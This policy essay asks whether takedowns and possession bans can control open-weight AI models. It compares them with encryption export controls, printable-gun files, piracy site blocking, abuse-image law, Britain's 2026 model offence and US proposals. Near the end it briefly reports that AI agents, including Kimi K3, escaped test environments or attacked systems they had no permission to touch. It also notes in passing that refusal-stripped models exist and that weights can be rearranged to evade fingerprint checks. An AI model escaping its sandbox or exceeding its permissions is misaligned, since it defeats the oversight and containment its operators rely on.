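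Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. NPR's interviewees mentioned cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal, because people run these models on their own machines and the developer has no record of what they do. In one example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for attacking a building.

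### Do takedowns stop anyone?

Bengio and colleagues conclude that removing a model from a website such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. They add that motivated people can still get the model if somebody has saved a copy or posted it elsewhere.

For the effect on casual users, they cite one source, the Hugging Face page of GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, made this model in 2022 by fine-tuning an open-weight model on posts from a 4chan board full of racist abuse. He let it post more than 30,000 messages on the board and put the weights on Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face had no policy for such a case and first considered keeping the model up with more warnings and fewer easy ways to use it. The company eventually blocked access completely.

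The page is evidence that Hugging Face stopped offering the file, but it doesn't record how many people looked for the model afterwards or how many of them gave up. According to an account in The Gradient (2022), people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it, and several of them then offered copies elsewhere and posted links on Twitter, Reddit and other popular sites. A casual user could therefore still have found a copy without much effort, at least for a while.

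In a larger case, Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to reproduce the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment companies. People had used many of these models to make sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. But Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save what they could.

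404 Media found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The archivists had a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name and get a link to the new copy. They also indexed the models by checksum, which Hugging Face could in principle use to find exact copies, but not altered ones.

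If about 5,000 of 50,000 models reappeared on Hugging Face, roughly nine in ten did not. This is better evidence than the GPT-4chan page that takedowns hinder casual users, but it is still indirect. The missing models may be on other websites or private drives, and many may never have had many users. Nobody has published a count of people who looked for a removed model and failed to get it.

There is stronger evidence that takedowns fail to stop motivated people. Removing a file from a website doesn't delete the copies other people have saved, and supporters of LLaMA, GPT-4chan and the Civitai models put copies back online. But these cases became news partly because the copies survived. If a little-known model vanished after a takedown, journalists would probably never hear of it, so these cases don't show how often a determined search succeeds.

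One motivated person can also do the work for many casual users. After Presser wrote his script, other people only needed to run it, and the Civitai archivists' website made finding a deleted model about as easy as an ordinary search. The maker of the tool in the Financial Times report told NPR that he is working to keep it available even if sites like Hugging Face remove the altered models. A takedown is therefore most likely to keep casual users from getting a model if it is obscure and nobody else cares enough to repost it.

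## How have earlier bans on copyable things fared?

Governments have tried to restrict four kinds of files that anyone can copy: encryption software, designs for printable guns, pirated films and images of child sexual abuse. None of these bans removed the files from circulation. Some still changed what ordinary people did, mainly where they had a legal alternative and where websites and internet providers cooperated. The ban on abuse images has lasted instead because the images have no lawful use and every copy wrongs the child in it.

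### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence. Americans could legally possess the software at home, but the government was trying to keep a copyable thing away from foreigners.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and users outside the United States soon had it. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction would have made little difference to the supply, because foreign users could already copy PGP from one another.

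The rules also did not cover code printed on paper. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code. Three years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of the code for a new version of PGP and turned it back into working software.

The US government moved many encryption products to a civilian control list in December 1996 (Bureau of Export Administration, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, 1996), but people still needed licences to export them. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written on his course website. Officials counted posting code online as an export unless the person took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. They told Junger he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence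 but would need one for an electronic version containing controlled code.

Junger sued, as did Daniel Bernstein, who began his case as a graduate student. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), the majority reasoned that source code is speech and that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before that happened.

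The ruling in Junger's case has lasted longer. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. Code keeps this protection even though it also does something when a computer runs it, but that function gives the government more reason to regulate it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the government must show that its rule will reduce a real harm "in a direct and material way". They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

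A ban on weights that have already spread could have trouble passing this test, since the government would have to explain how punishing one more holder materially reduces the danger. But it is unclear whether the ruling covers weights at all. The judges protected source code, which people write and read. Researchers study and exchange weights, but nobody reads billions of them the way people read code.

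In January 2000 the government mostly gave up on controlling published code. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone post open-source encryption code (code that others may use without paying a royalty) after emailing the agency a copy or the web address. The agency did not review the code first, and posting it did not count as knowingly exporting to a forbidden country just because someone there might download it. The agency kept its embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. Companies still had to submit many commercial products for technical review, and needed a licence to sell some of them to foreign governments. In 2002 the agency, now renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), let companies export stronger mass-market products to most countries after a 30-day review.

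These rules worked best against companies, which had offices, customers and something to lose. During the 1990s American software firms sold foreign customers versions of their products with deliberately short encryption keys, often 40 bits long. The 2000 rule freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from most controls. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 64-bit key takes about 17 million times as much work to guess as a 40-bit one. People who relied on ordinary commercial software therefore had weaker protection for years, while anyone who knew about PGP could get strong encryption for free.

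That gave intelligence agencies some extra time to read ordinary traffic, though outsiders can't easily judge how much this helped. But in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, lists encryption among the technologies for which overly strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives.

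### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic parts. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down, because it considered posting them an unlicensed export of technical data about weapons. By the group's count, people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Defense Distributed obeyed, but others put the files on The Pirate Bay and similar sites.

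Wilson's group sued in 2015, also on free-speech grounds. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let it publish, but several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement the night before it was due to take full effect. Wilson then began selling the files to customers in the United States, which did not count as export. In 2021 an appeals court let responsibility for the files pass to the Commerce Department, whose rules require a licence to post files that are ready to load into a printer and produce a gun.

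In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. California requires a licence to make a gun with a 3D printer and lets people sue those who unlawfully distribute the files. Laws like these can stop a business from shipping files to New Jersey, and they give large websites a reason to refuse gun designs. They do little about a file that someone has already saved or can get from a foreign site.

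Meanwhile the designs improved, and by 2020 hobbyists had published plans for a semi-automatic carbine intended for countries where people can't legally buy gun parts. The download count for the Liberator therefore understates how much the supply has grown. Fewer people made a gun than downloaded the files, since many of those who downloaded them in 2013 were probably just curious.

Printed guns are easier to police than encryption because the finished product is an object. A Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison in 2014 after police found printed guns at his home. Prosecutors could use ordinary firearms law without controlling the files. The nearest equivalent for a large AI model is the hardware that runs it, but a model can do damage through words or code sent from that hardware, without leaving an object for police to find.

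### Films and music

Piracy offers much better evidence than encryption or guns, because researchers can count film sales and visits to websites. The evidence suggests that cutting off access to pirated films leads some people to pay for them, but only if the authorities cut off enough of it at once.

The best-known case is Megaupload, a site where users stored files and shared links to them. It held 25 petabytes of data, as much as about 16,000 copies of Kimi K3's weights, and much of that was pirated film. In January 2012 the US Department of Justice seized its servers, and within days nobody could download anything from it. People who had stored lawful files there also lost access to them.

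Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, measured how Megaupload's shutdown affected three major film studios' digital sales and rentals in 12 countries. They compared changes between countries because Christmas fell just before the shutdown and sales were changing anyway, which made a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. About 17 per cent of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site in December 2011, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of Americans. If the shutdown made pirates pay for films, legal sales should have risen more in Spain than in the United States, relative to their earlier trends.

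Sales followed that pattern. For each extra percentage point of internet users who had visited Megaupload, a country's weekly digital sales rose by 2.5 to 3.3 per cent more than they otherwise would have. Across the 12 countries, the researchers estimate that the shutdown raised digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks. They repeated the analysis for the following winter, when there was no shutdown, and found no similar rise.

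Few of Megaupload's users became customers, however. The researchers' estimates come to about 53,000 to 66,000 extra sales and rentals a week, while the two sites had about 24 million visitors in those countries in the month before the shutdown. That is roughly one extra transaction a week for every 400 visitors. The true number was probably higher, because the data leave out other studios, DVDs and streaming subscriptions. Danaher and Smith also note that the publicity frightened other file-hosting sites into changing their policies, and that pirates may have found new sources after the 18 weeks ended.

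Seizing a company's servers takes a criminal case and, often, help from another country. Courts can more easily order internet providers to block a site, which leaves the files where they are and only makes them harder to reach. British courts ordered six providers, which together had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared the three rounds of blocking using records from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people, but for the two earlier rounds the company released only averages for ten groups of users. Every user faced the same blocks, but daily visitors to the blocked sites lost more than people who had never used them, so the researchers tested whether heavier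 users changed their behaviour more.

| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid legal sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2012) | Down 80 to 95 per cent | Up at other torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 (November 2013) | Down 80 to 90 per cent | Down at file-hosting sites; no sign of a fall at torrent sites | Up |
| 53 (November 2014) | Down 88 per cent | Down | Up |

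When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users went elsewhere. The group of heaviest users cut its visits to the site from an average of 231 a month to about 12. But this group's visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103 a month, and some of its members began using virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around the block by making a user appear to be in another country. After the 53-site block, by contrast, the people affected used paid streaming sites 7 to 12 per cent more than they otherwise would have, and some who had not been visiting those sites seem to have subscribed.

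Danaher and colleagues explain the difference by the effort of finding a replacement. A regular pirate who loses one site probably knows another, but one who loses dozens has to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk downloading a virus, so paying a few pounds a month for Netflix starts to look reasonable. The data can't rule out another explanation, that blocking many sites persuades people the authorities are serious.

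Even the largest block did not stop the heaviest users of pirate sites. The 2014 data include 122 people who visited the targeted sites at least 50 times a month before the block. Their visits to all pirate sites fell from about 264 a month to 78, still more than two a day. The block probably did not cause all of that fall, because people selected for unusually heavy use often use less later.

The size of the overall fall in piracy is uncertain. Smith reported in *Website Blocking Revisited* that the 53-site block reduced total piracy by 22 per cent among affected users. In the 2020 paper, he and his colleagues declined to estimate the fall at unblocked pirate sites, because heavier users were already visiting those sites less before the block. The results for 19 sites are based on only ten groups, and the rise in legal viewing narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance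 under the researchers' strictest test.

In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, an earlier version of the blocking study, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclose that their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the big film studios. They state that nobody outside the team had control over the research. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher says the centre guarantees his right to publish his results regardless of what the studios think of them. The group did publish the finding that blocking The Pirate Bay produced no lasting increase in legal sales, which is unlikely to have pleased the studios.

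Danaher and colleagues cite two studies by other researchers that reached similar conclusions about single sites. Poort and co-authors found no lasting fall in piracy after Dutch providers blocked The Pirate Bay. Aguiar and co-authors found that after the shutdown of Kino.to, a German site that linked to films stored elsewhere, legal viewing did not increase and new linking sites replaced it. In both cases the films stayed online. By contrast, Reimers found that when publishers had pirated copies of e-books taken down and removed from search results, sales of those titles rose by 15 per cent.

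Laws against the people who download or share files are closer to a possession offence than website blocks are. In Sweden, Adermon and Liang found that a 2009 law making it easier to pursue pirates in court raised music sales by 36 per cent, but sales returned to normal after six months, when people saw that enforcement was lax. Bhattacharjee and co-authors found that American record companies' threats to sue individuals made people share fewer files, yet most of the music stayed available. McKenzie found no increase in box-office revenue from laws in six countries that warn and then penalise pirates. Pursuing individuals can deter many of them for a while, but it is expensive and unpopular, and Danaher and colleagues report that governments have become less willing to do it.

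Courts have been more reluctant to punish people who write software that others misuse. Japanese police arrested two users of Winny, a file-sharing program, in 2003, and both were later convicted. Police also arrested its developer, Isamu Kaneko, and a trial court fined him 1.5 million yen for assisting infringement. He was acquitted on appeal, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011. It held that a developer is not an accomplice merely because he knows some people may misuse a program with lawful uses. He would have to know of particular crimes in advance, or accept a high probability that more than a few users would use the program illegally. A developer of a general-purpose AI model could make much the same defence.

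### Images of child sexual abuse

Many countries make it a crime simply to have an image of child sexual abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the First Amendment allows a state to do this. Police had found four illegal photographs at Clyde Osborne's home, and an Ohio court had sentenced him to six months in prison. Osborne relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Court had struck down a ban on having obscene material at home.

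The Court ruled against him on this point by six votes to three, although it ordered a new trial because the jury instructions were faulty. Ohio was trying to protect children, whereas Georgia had been trying to protect the minds of people who looked at obscenity, which the Court did not consider a legitimate aim for the state. The justices accepted Ohio's argument that punishing buyers reduces demand, and so reduces the incentive to abuse more children. They added that the images permanently record a child's abuse and continue to harm the victim for years, so the state may encourage people to destroy them. Abusers may also use the images to persuade other children to take part.

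Ohio told the Court that the trade had gone underground and that it could no longer solve the problem by pursuing only producers and distributors. By then, nineteen states had banned possession. Ohio's argument is the opposite of the thesis about weights, because the state turned to a possession offence after its other controls had failed to stop the images from spreading.

The case dates from before the web, when images usually circulated as photographs or in magazines. Free copying has weakened the argument about demand, because someone who downloads an old image isn't paying anyone to make a new one, though some groups do expect members to contribute new material. It hasn't weakened the argument about continuing harm. If 1,000 people have an image and police delete one copy, one fewer person is looking at that child's abuse. The law therefore does some good each time a copy is removed,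 even if others are never found.

Online services find many of these images by hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of known illegal files. The company doing the checking needs only the list, so its staff don't have to keep or look at the images. Resizing a picture or saving it again can change an ordinary checksum, so services use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture still looks the same. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Hany Farid of Dartmouth College in 2009.

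A simpler kind of perceptual hash shows how this works. The program shrinks a picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. In each row it compares every square with its neighbour on the right, and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if not. The eight comparisons in each of the eight rows give 64 bits. Resizing the picture hardly affects which squares are brighter, so two versions might differ in two or three bits, while unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of the 64. The service chooses how many differences to tolerate, and a higher limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. A newly made image won't match anything until somebody adds it to the list.

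Hash matching finds many files. American law requires online services to report the abuse images they discover, but not to search for them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects the reports, received about 1.1 million in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. The total dropped to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could by then combine reports about the same widely shared file.

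These figures don't show whether the number of images in circulation has gone up or down. Reports may rise because there are more images, because more companies are searching or because the same image turns up repeatedly. They may fall because a service has encrypted its users' messages and can no longer search them. There is also no comparison group like the lightly affected users in the British blocking study. Hash matching removes known images from services that use it and leads police to some offenders, but it has not ended the trade.

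Whether a host uses the technique also depends on what the law requires and what the company wants. In their case against Megaupload, American prosecutors alleged that the company had a way to identify child abuse images but did not use it to remove pirated films.

### How a general-purpose model compares

The British pirates had a good legal substitute, because Netflix offered many of the same kinds of films. Most users of a banned open-weight model would have one too, either a hosted model or another open-weight model that was still legal. Judging by the evidence from piracy, many would probably switch, especially if the banned model disappeared from all the main websites in the same week.

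A hosted model helps with everything except the requests its safeguards block, and those are the requests that would justify the ban. People who want help with them have no lawful alternative. A film studio profits whenever a casual pirate starts paying, even if the 122 keenest carry on. But a government worried about biological weapons gains very little by moving 10,000 hobbyists to a hosted service if the one person planning an attack keeps a copy. Extra difficulty may stop a few would-be attackers who are disorganised and give up easily, though studies of film pirates don't show how many.

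Cooperation from hosts is more promising. Hugging Face stores the weights itself, as Megaupload stored films, so taking down the only public copy of a model removes the source. Once people have copied the model elsewhere, the same takedown is more like blocking The Pirate Bay alone. The British results suggest that a government should approach all the big hosts at once and expect determined users to get around the takedowns anyway.

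The main difference between a general-purpose model and an abuse image is that the model has many lawful uses. Ohio's law made exceptions for people with a proper reason to have the material, such as doctors, researchers and judges, and few people needed these exceptions. A similar exception for a capable AI model would have to cover students, programmers, businesses and nearly everyone else who had downloaded it. Legislators can avoid this problem if a model's only purpose is illegal, which is the idea behind the British offence covering tools for generating abuse images. But the problem remains for a model that people use to write software and that could also answer a question about nerve agents.

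An abuse image records a crime against a particular person and injures that person just by existing, whereas a copy of such a model is dangerous because of what somebody might do with it. Deleting one copy of an abuse image is therefore worthwhile whatever happens to the rest, but deleting a copy of a model helps only if its holder would have misused it and can't easily get another. Once the weights have spread, the holder usually can get another.

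Fingerprints are also less useful for weights. As with the Civitai models, a checksum finds only exact copies, and the copies a government would most want to find have been altered to remove their refusals.

A more tolerant test, like a perceptual hash, might catch some of them, because light fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly. But it would also flag every harmless model built from the same original. Someone trying to avoid detection can also rearrange a model's internal units and their connections, which makes the file look quite different without changing the model's answers. A distilled model's weights need not resemble the original's at all. To recognise these versions, a host would have to run each suspicious model and test what it can do.

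## What can the law still do once copies have spread?

Britain's ban on possessing certain AI models looks like the best counterexample to the claim that possession bans fail once anyone can copy a file. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a tool for producing images of child sexual abuse. Even after such a model has spread, police can charge a suspect with having it. But the law doesn't cover general-purpose models, and a ban that did would mostly affect companies and casual users. Governments can do more to limit the harm from those models by putting duties on the companies that store and run them, punishing harmful use and improving defences.

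### A model that is illegal to have

Britain had already banned abuse images, including those made with AI, but not the models used to make them. According to a Home Office factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders take ordinary image models and fine-tune them on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of one child. Some make significant profits by selling the results to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

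Section 72 adds the new offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating abuse images, or in helping to create them, and to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights are information in electronic form, so a defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that a file isn't an object. Because a service counts as a thing, the offence also covers people who keep the weights to themselves and charge others for pictures.

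Whether a file is illegal depends on what someone made or altered it to do, not on what its current holder plans to do with it. Someone who knowingly keeps a model fine-tuned to produce abuse images possesses a CSA image-generator even if they never run it, but someone who downloads an ordinary image model intending to misuse it does not.

The accused can raise several defences but has to prove them. One covers people who received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another covers people who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was, much as in British drug law. The Act also protects the intelligence agencies, staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and people investigating crime. The Home Office says ministers will be able to let suitable organisations hold such models for testing.

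A website that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes or blocks it once it finds out. Network operators that only pass data along also commit no offence.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Directors and managers who consent to or connive at an offence by their company are personally guilty. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months also comes under the notification rules for sex offenders, so police can keep track of them after release.

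Section 72 may not yet be in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but under section 255 most of its provisions start only on dates that ministers choose. Only some of these started on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. The official legislation website still marked section 72 as "prospective" in late August.

### When a general model is merely capable

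A general image model may be able to produce abuse images even though its developer made it for ordinary pictures. The Act's words "made or adapted for use" appear to exclude such a model. A Home Office factsheet, which doesn't bind a court, supports this reading. It says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse.

The law is less clear when someone strips all the filters from a general image model. That person has adapted the model, which may now produce abuse images along with everything else it used to refuse. If the aim was to make legal pornography, a prosecutor would have to argue that the person had also adapted the model for abuse images. Section 72 does not specify whose purpose counts. A seller's advertisement or a folder of training pictures would settle the question of purpose in many cases. Without such evidence,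 a later holder could plausibly claim not to have known why a stranger altered the file.

The same wording would do little about models that can help develop biological weapons. A law against models "made or adapted" for that purpose would cover a model fine-tuned for it, but not a general-purpose model that learned biology from textbooks and can give the same help. It would probably also miss most of the thousands of language models whose makers have removed every kind of refusal, since few of those makers had biological weapons in mind. If legislators wrote "capable of", the law would cover all these models and their many lawful users, so section 72 is a suitable template only for models that have almost no lawful use.

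Parliament took a different approach to tools that make fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. Section 99 of the Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply such a tool, but not to possess one. The maximum sentence is three years. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, and in October the Home Office published guidance on it for police.

Adults can consent to a fake intimate image of themselves, so a person may have a lawful use for the tool. This is probably why section 99 does not cover possession. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had made or supplied the tool for producing such images. An app advertised as a way to undress women in photographs would clearly meet this test, but a general image editor probably would not.

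Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. A company that hosts its model can take these steps at any time, but a developer that publishes weights must take them before release, for instance when choosing training data. It is unclear how much a court would expect of such a developer.

### The American bill on Chinese AI

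The closest American proposal, introduced by Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri on 29 January 2025, would have banned imports. Shortly before, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused American technology shares to fall sharply. The announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), presented the bill as a way to stop American money, data and ingenuity from helping a rival. It did not mention criminals misusing the model.

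The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a bill included in AGORA's database of AI laws and proposals (2025), would prohibit importing any AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China. The ban would start 180 days after enactment. It would cover technology or intellectual property that could be used to contribute to AI capabilities, including software, hard drives and any copyrighted work. Wilful violators would face the criminal penalties of US export law, which for an individual are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

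Some commentators concluded that an American who downloaded DeepSeek's weights could go to prison under the bill. Its text supports that reading, because downloading brings Chinese software into the country. But the bill does not define importation, and a court might decide that a download does not count. Taken literally, the bill would also cover a Chinese research paper on machine learning.

Even if downloads counted, the ban would apply only when a file crossed the border. Anyone could download a Chinese model during the first 180 days and keep it, and copying it later from another American would not obviously be an import. Congress did not take up the idea. AGORA still listed the bill as proposed in May 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

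The question came up again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* described new ideas in Washington that could effectively cut off access to Chinese open models, and compared them to Hawley's. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House preferred to ban specific models.

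The government would probably need a new law to do this. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. A new law could face a free-speech challenge, as the encryption rules did, because it is unclear whether weights are speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

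### Supply, deterrence and arrest

A possession ban can reduce the supply of a dangerous thing, deter people from keeping it, and give police grounds to act once they find a suspect. Copying weakens some of these functions more than others.

Once a popular model has spread, seizing copies does little to reduce the supply. But many models covered by section 72 may never have spread. A man who fine-tunes a model on pictures of one child may have only a handful of customers, and if police quickly arrest him and all his customers, they may recover every copy. The ban then works much as it would for a physical object, because the file is still scarce.

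Deterrence survives in part, but it gets weaker as the number of holders grows, because police can investigate only so many people:

yearly risk to each holder = holders caught in a year ÷ number of holders

If police catch 20 holders a year, each holder's annual risk of being caught is 1 in 5 when there are 100 holders, but 1 in 5,000 when there are 100,000. Longer sentences can make up for some of this drop, but people who think they will never be caught tend not to worry much about them.

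Police can keep the risk of arrest fairly high if they care enough about the crime. Police in England and Wales arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, a summary of a Guardian report. The Home Office factsheet cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children. Even if all of them were offending online, which is very unlikely, about 1 in 70 would be arrested each year. Police could hardly justify a similar effort against people who have a banned chatbot and mostly use it to write software.

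Britain is now testing whether a possession ban deters people from keeping another kind of file. Since 6 November 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess certain pornographic images, including realistic depictions of strangulation. *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that the government treats possession as a continuing act, so people who already had such images needed to delete them by that date. A detective told the Guardian that compliance would be difficult to monitor, and the head of her unit said police must focus on distributors. It is too early to know how many people deleted their images.

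Companies are easier to deter than private holders. A company has auditors, assets that a court can seize, and employees who may report it, so most companies would delete a banned model even if a raid were very unlikely.

Once copies have spread, a possession ban is most useful as a ground for arrest, because police can arrest someone for having a copy no matter how many others exist. Suppose police suspect a man of grooming children online and find a fine-tuned image model on his laptop, but no images, perhaps because he deleted them. Only section 72 lets them charge him for the model, and a conviction may protect children he would otherwise have harmed.

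The Act also lets border officers make travellers unlock their phones and laptops on reasonable suspicion that the devices hold abuse images. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 per cent yielded useful intelligence. The scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for images already in a police database, so it would not detect an AI model. But a match can lead to an arrest and a full search of the device, which might find one.

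This works because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep a model built for abuse. With a general-purpose model, possession is very weak evidence of bad intentions. If a million people hold a banned model and ten of them are planning an attack, a randomly chosen holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the ten. Police would need other evidence to find the attackers, though once they had it, a possession charge might let them make an arrest sooner. The ban would also let police arrest any of the other 999,990 holders, which is a lot of power to give them for the chance of an earlier arrest.

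### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. The largest models take hours to copy, but this doesn't affect his argument.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agrees in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that bans are not a useful measure and would not address his main security concerns. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes his reason, that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His opposition carries some weight because Anthropic sells access to hosted models and, as he acknowledges, would gain if the government banned free competitors. But the New York Times reported that Anthropic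 and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes Peng and disagrees with him. He calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but he wants the government to assess powerful models for safety and ban the ones that fail, including those with published weights. He argues that bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face, or run it on servers belonging to a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach all of these companies.

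MacCarthy also argues that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone. Governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people disobey. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, he writes, and make it as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else on the dark web (the part of the internet people reach through software that hides their identity).

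He is wrong that people would need a large platform, because LLaMA spread by BitTorrent. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks also offer open models and that users can run them on their own hardware. The comparison with guns is also weak, because nobody can copy a gun for free. Copyright is a better comparison, and Britain's blocking of pirate sites supports him there.

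Most casual users would stop using a banned model, as MacCarthy expects. Many never have a copy of the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that in one week of June, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular platform for accessing models, all came from Chinese companies. If the government ordered the main hosts to drop a model, people who use models this way would lose access immediately and probably choose another one.

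Peng is right about who would pay for this. The Atlantic Council cites a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies, which mentions a survey of founders in its network. Nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. The signatories have an interest in cheap models, but losing one would plausibly cost them money.

Whether it is worth stopping law-abiding users depends on the danger. If the government fears a deliberate attack, it gains very little by taking a model away from a startup. If it fears accidents, stopping law-abiding users makes sense because they do most of the ordinary work in which accidents happen. MacCarthy mentions several recent incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments or attacked systems they had no permission to touch. Most involved hosted models,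 but cybersecurity researchers reported that K3 had also escaped from its test environment. A company that obeyed a ban on an unreliable model would not connect it to its systems, which would make an accident less likely even if every criminal ignored the law.

Peng's argument is much stronger for organised criminals. MacCarthy's own examples of dark-web business include money laundering and stolen credit cards, and criminals evidently manage to buy both. A gang could download a banned model from a foreign site, alter and rename it, and rent servers abroad or through a front company. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or to a modified version hosted in Europe, and criminals would exploit any uncertainty. If American cloud companies cooperated, they would make it harder for a gang to run hundreds of copies of a large model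 for fraud or hacking, but they could do little to stop a gang that wanted only one evening's advice.

An American ban would not affect a foreign government with its own data centres. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach people and machines abroad, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to meet American safety rules before entering the US market.

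China may have its own reasons to hold back some models. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is moving towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones for security review and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. That would suit Americans who worry about criminals using the models. But it wouldn't recall models that had already been released, and the Chinese government would still have access to those it kept at home.

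### Rules that don't depend on finding the copies

A government can regulate a company that stores or runs models without knowing how many copies exist elsewhere. Section 72 only requires a website to remove an illegal model promptly after finding out about it, so a site like Hugging Face doesn't have to inspect every upload. But this also gives the site a reason not to look, because it would have to remove any illegal model it found.

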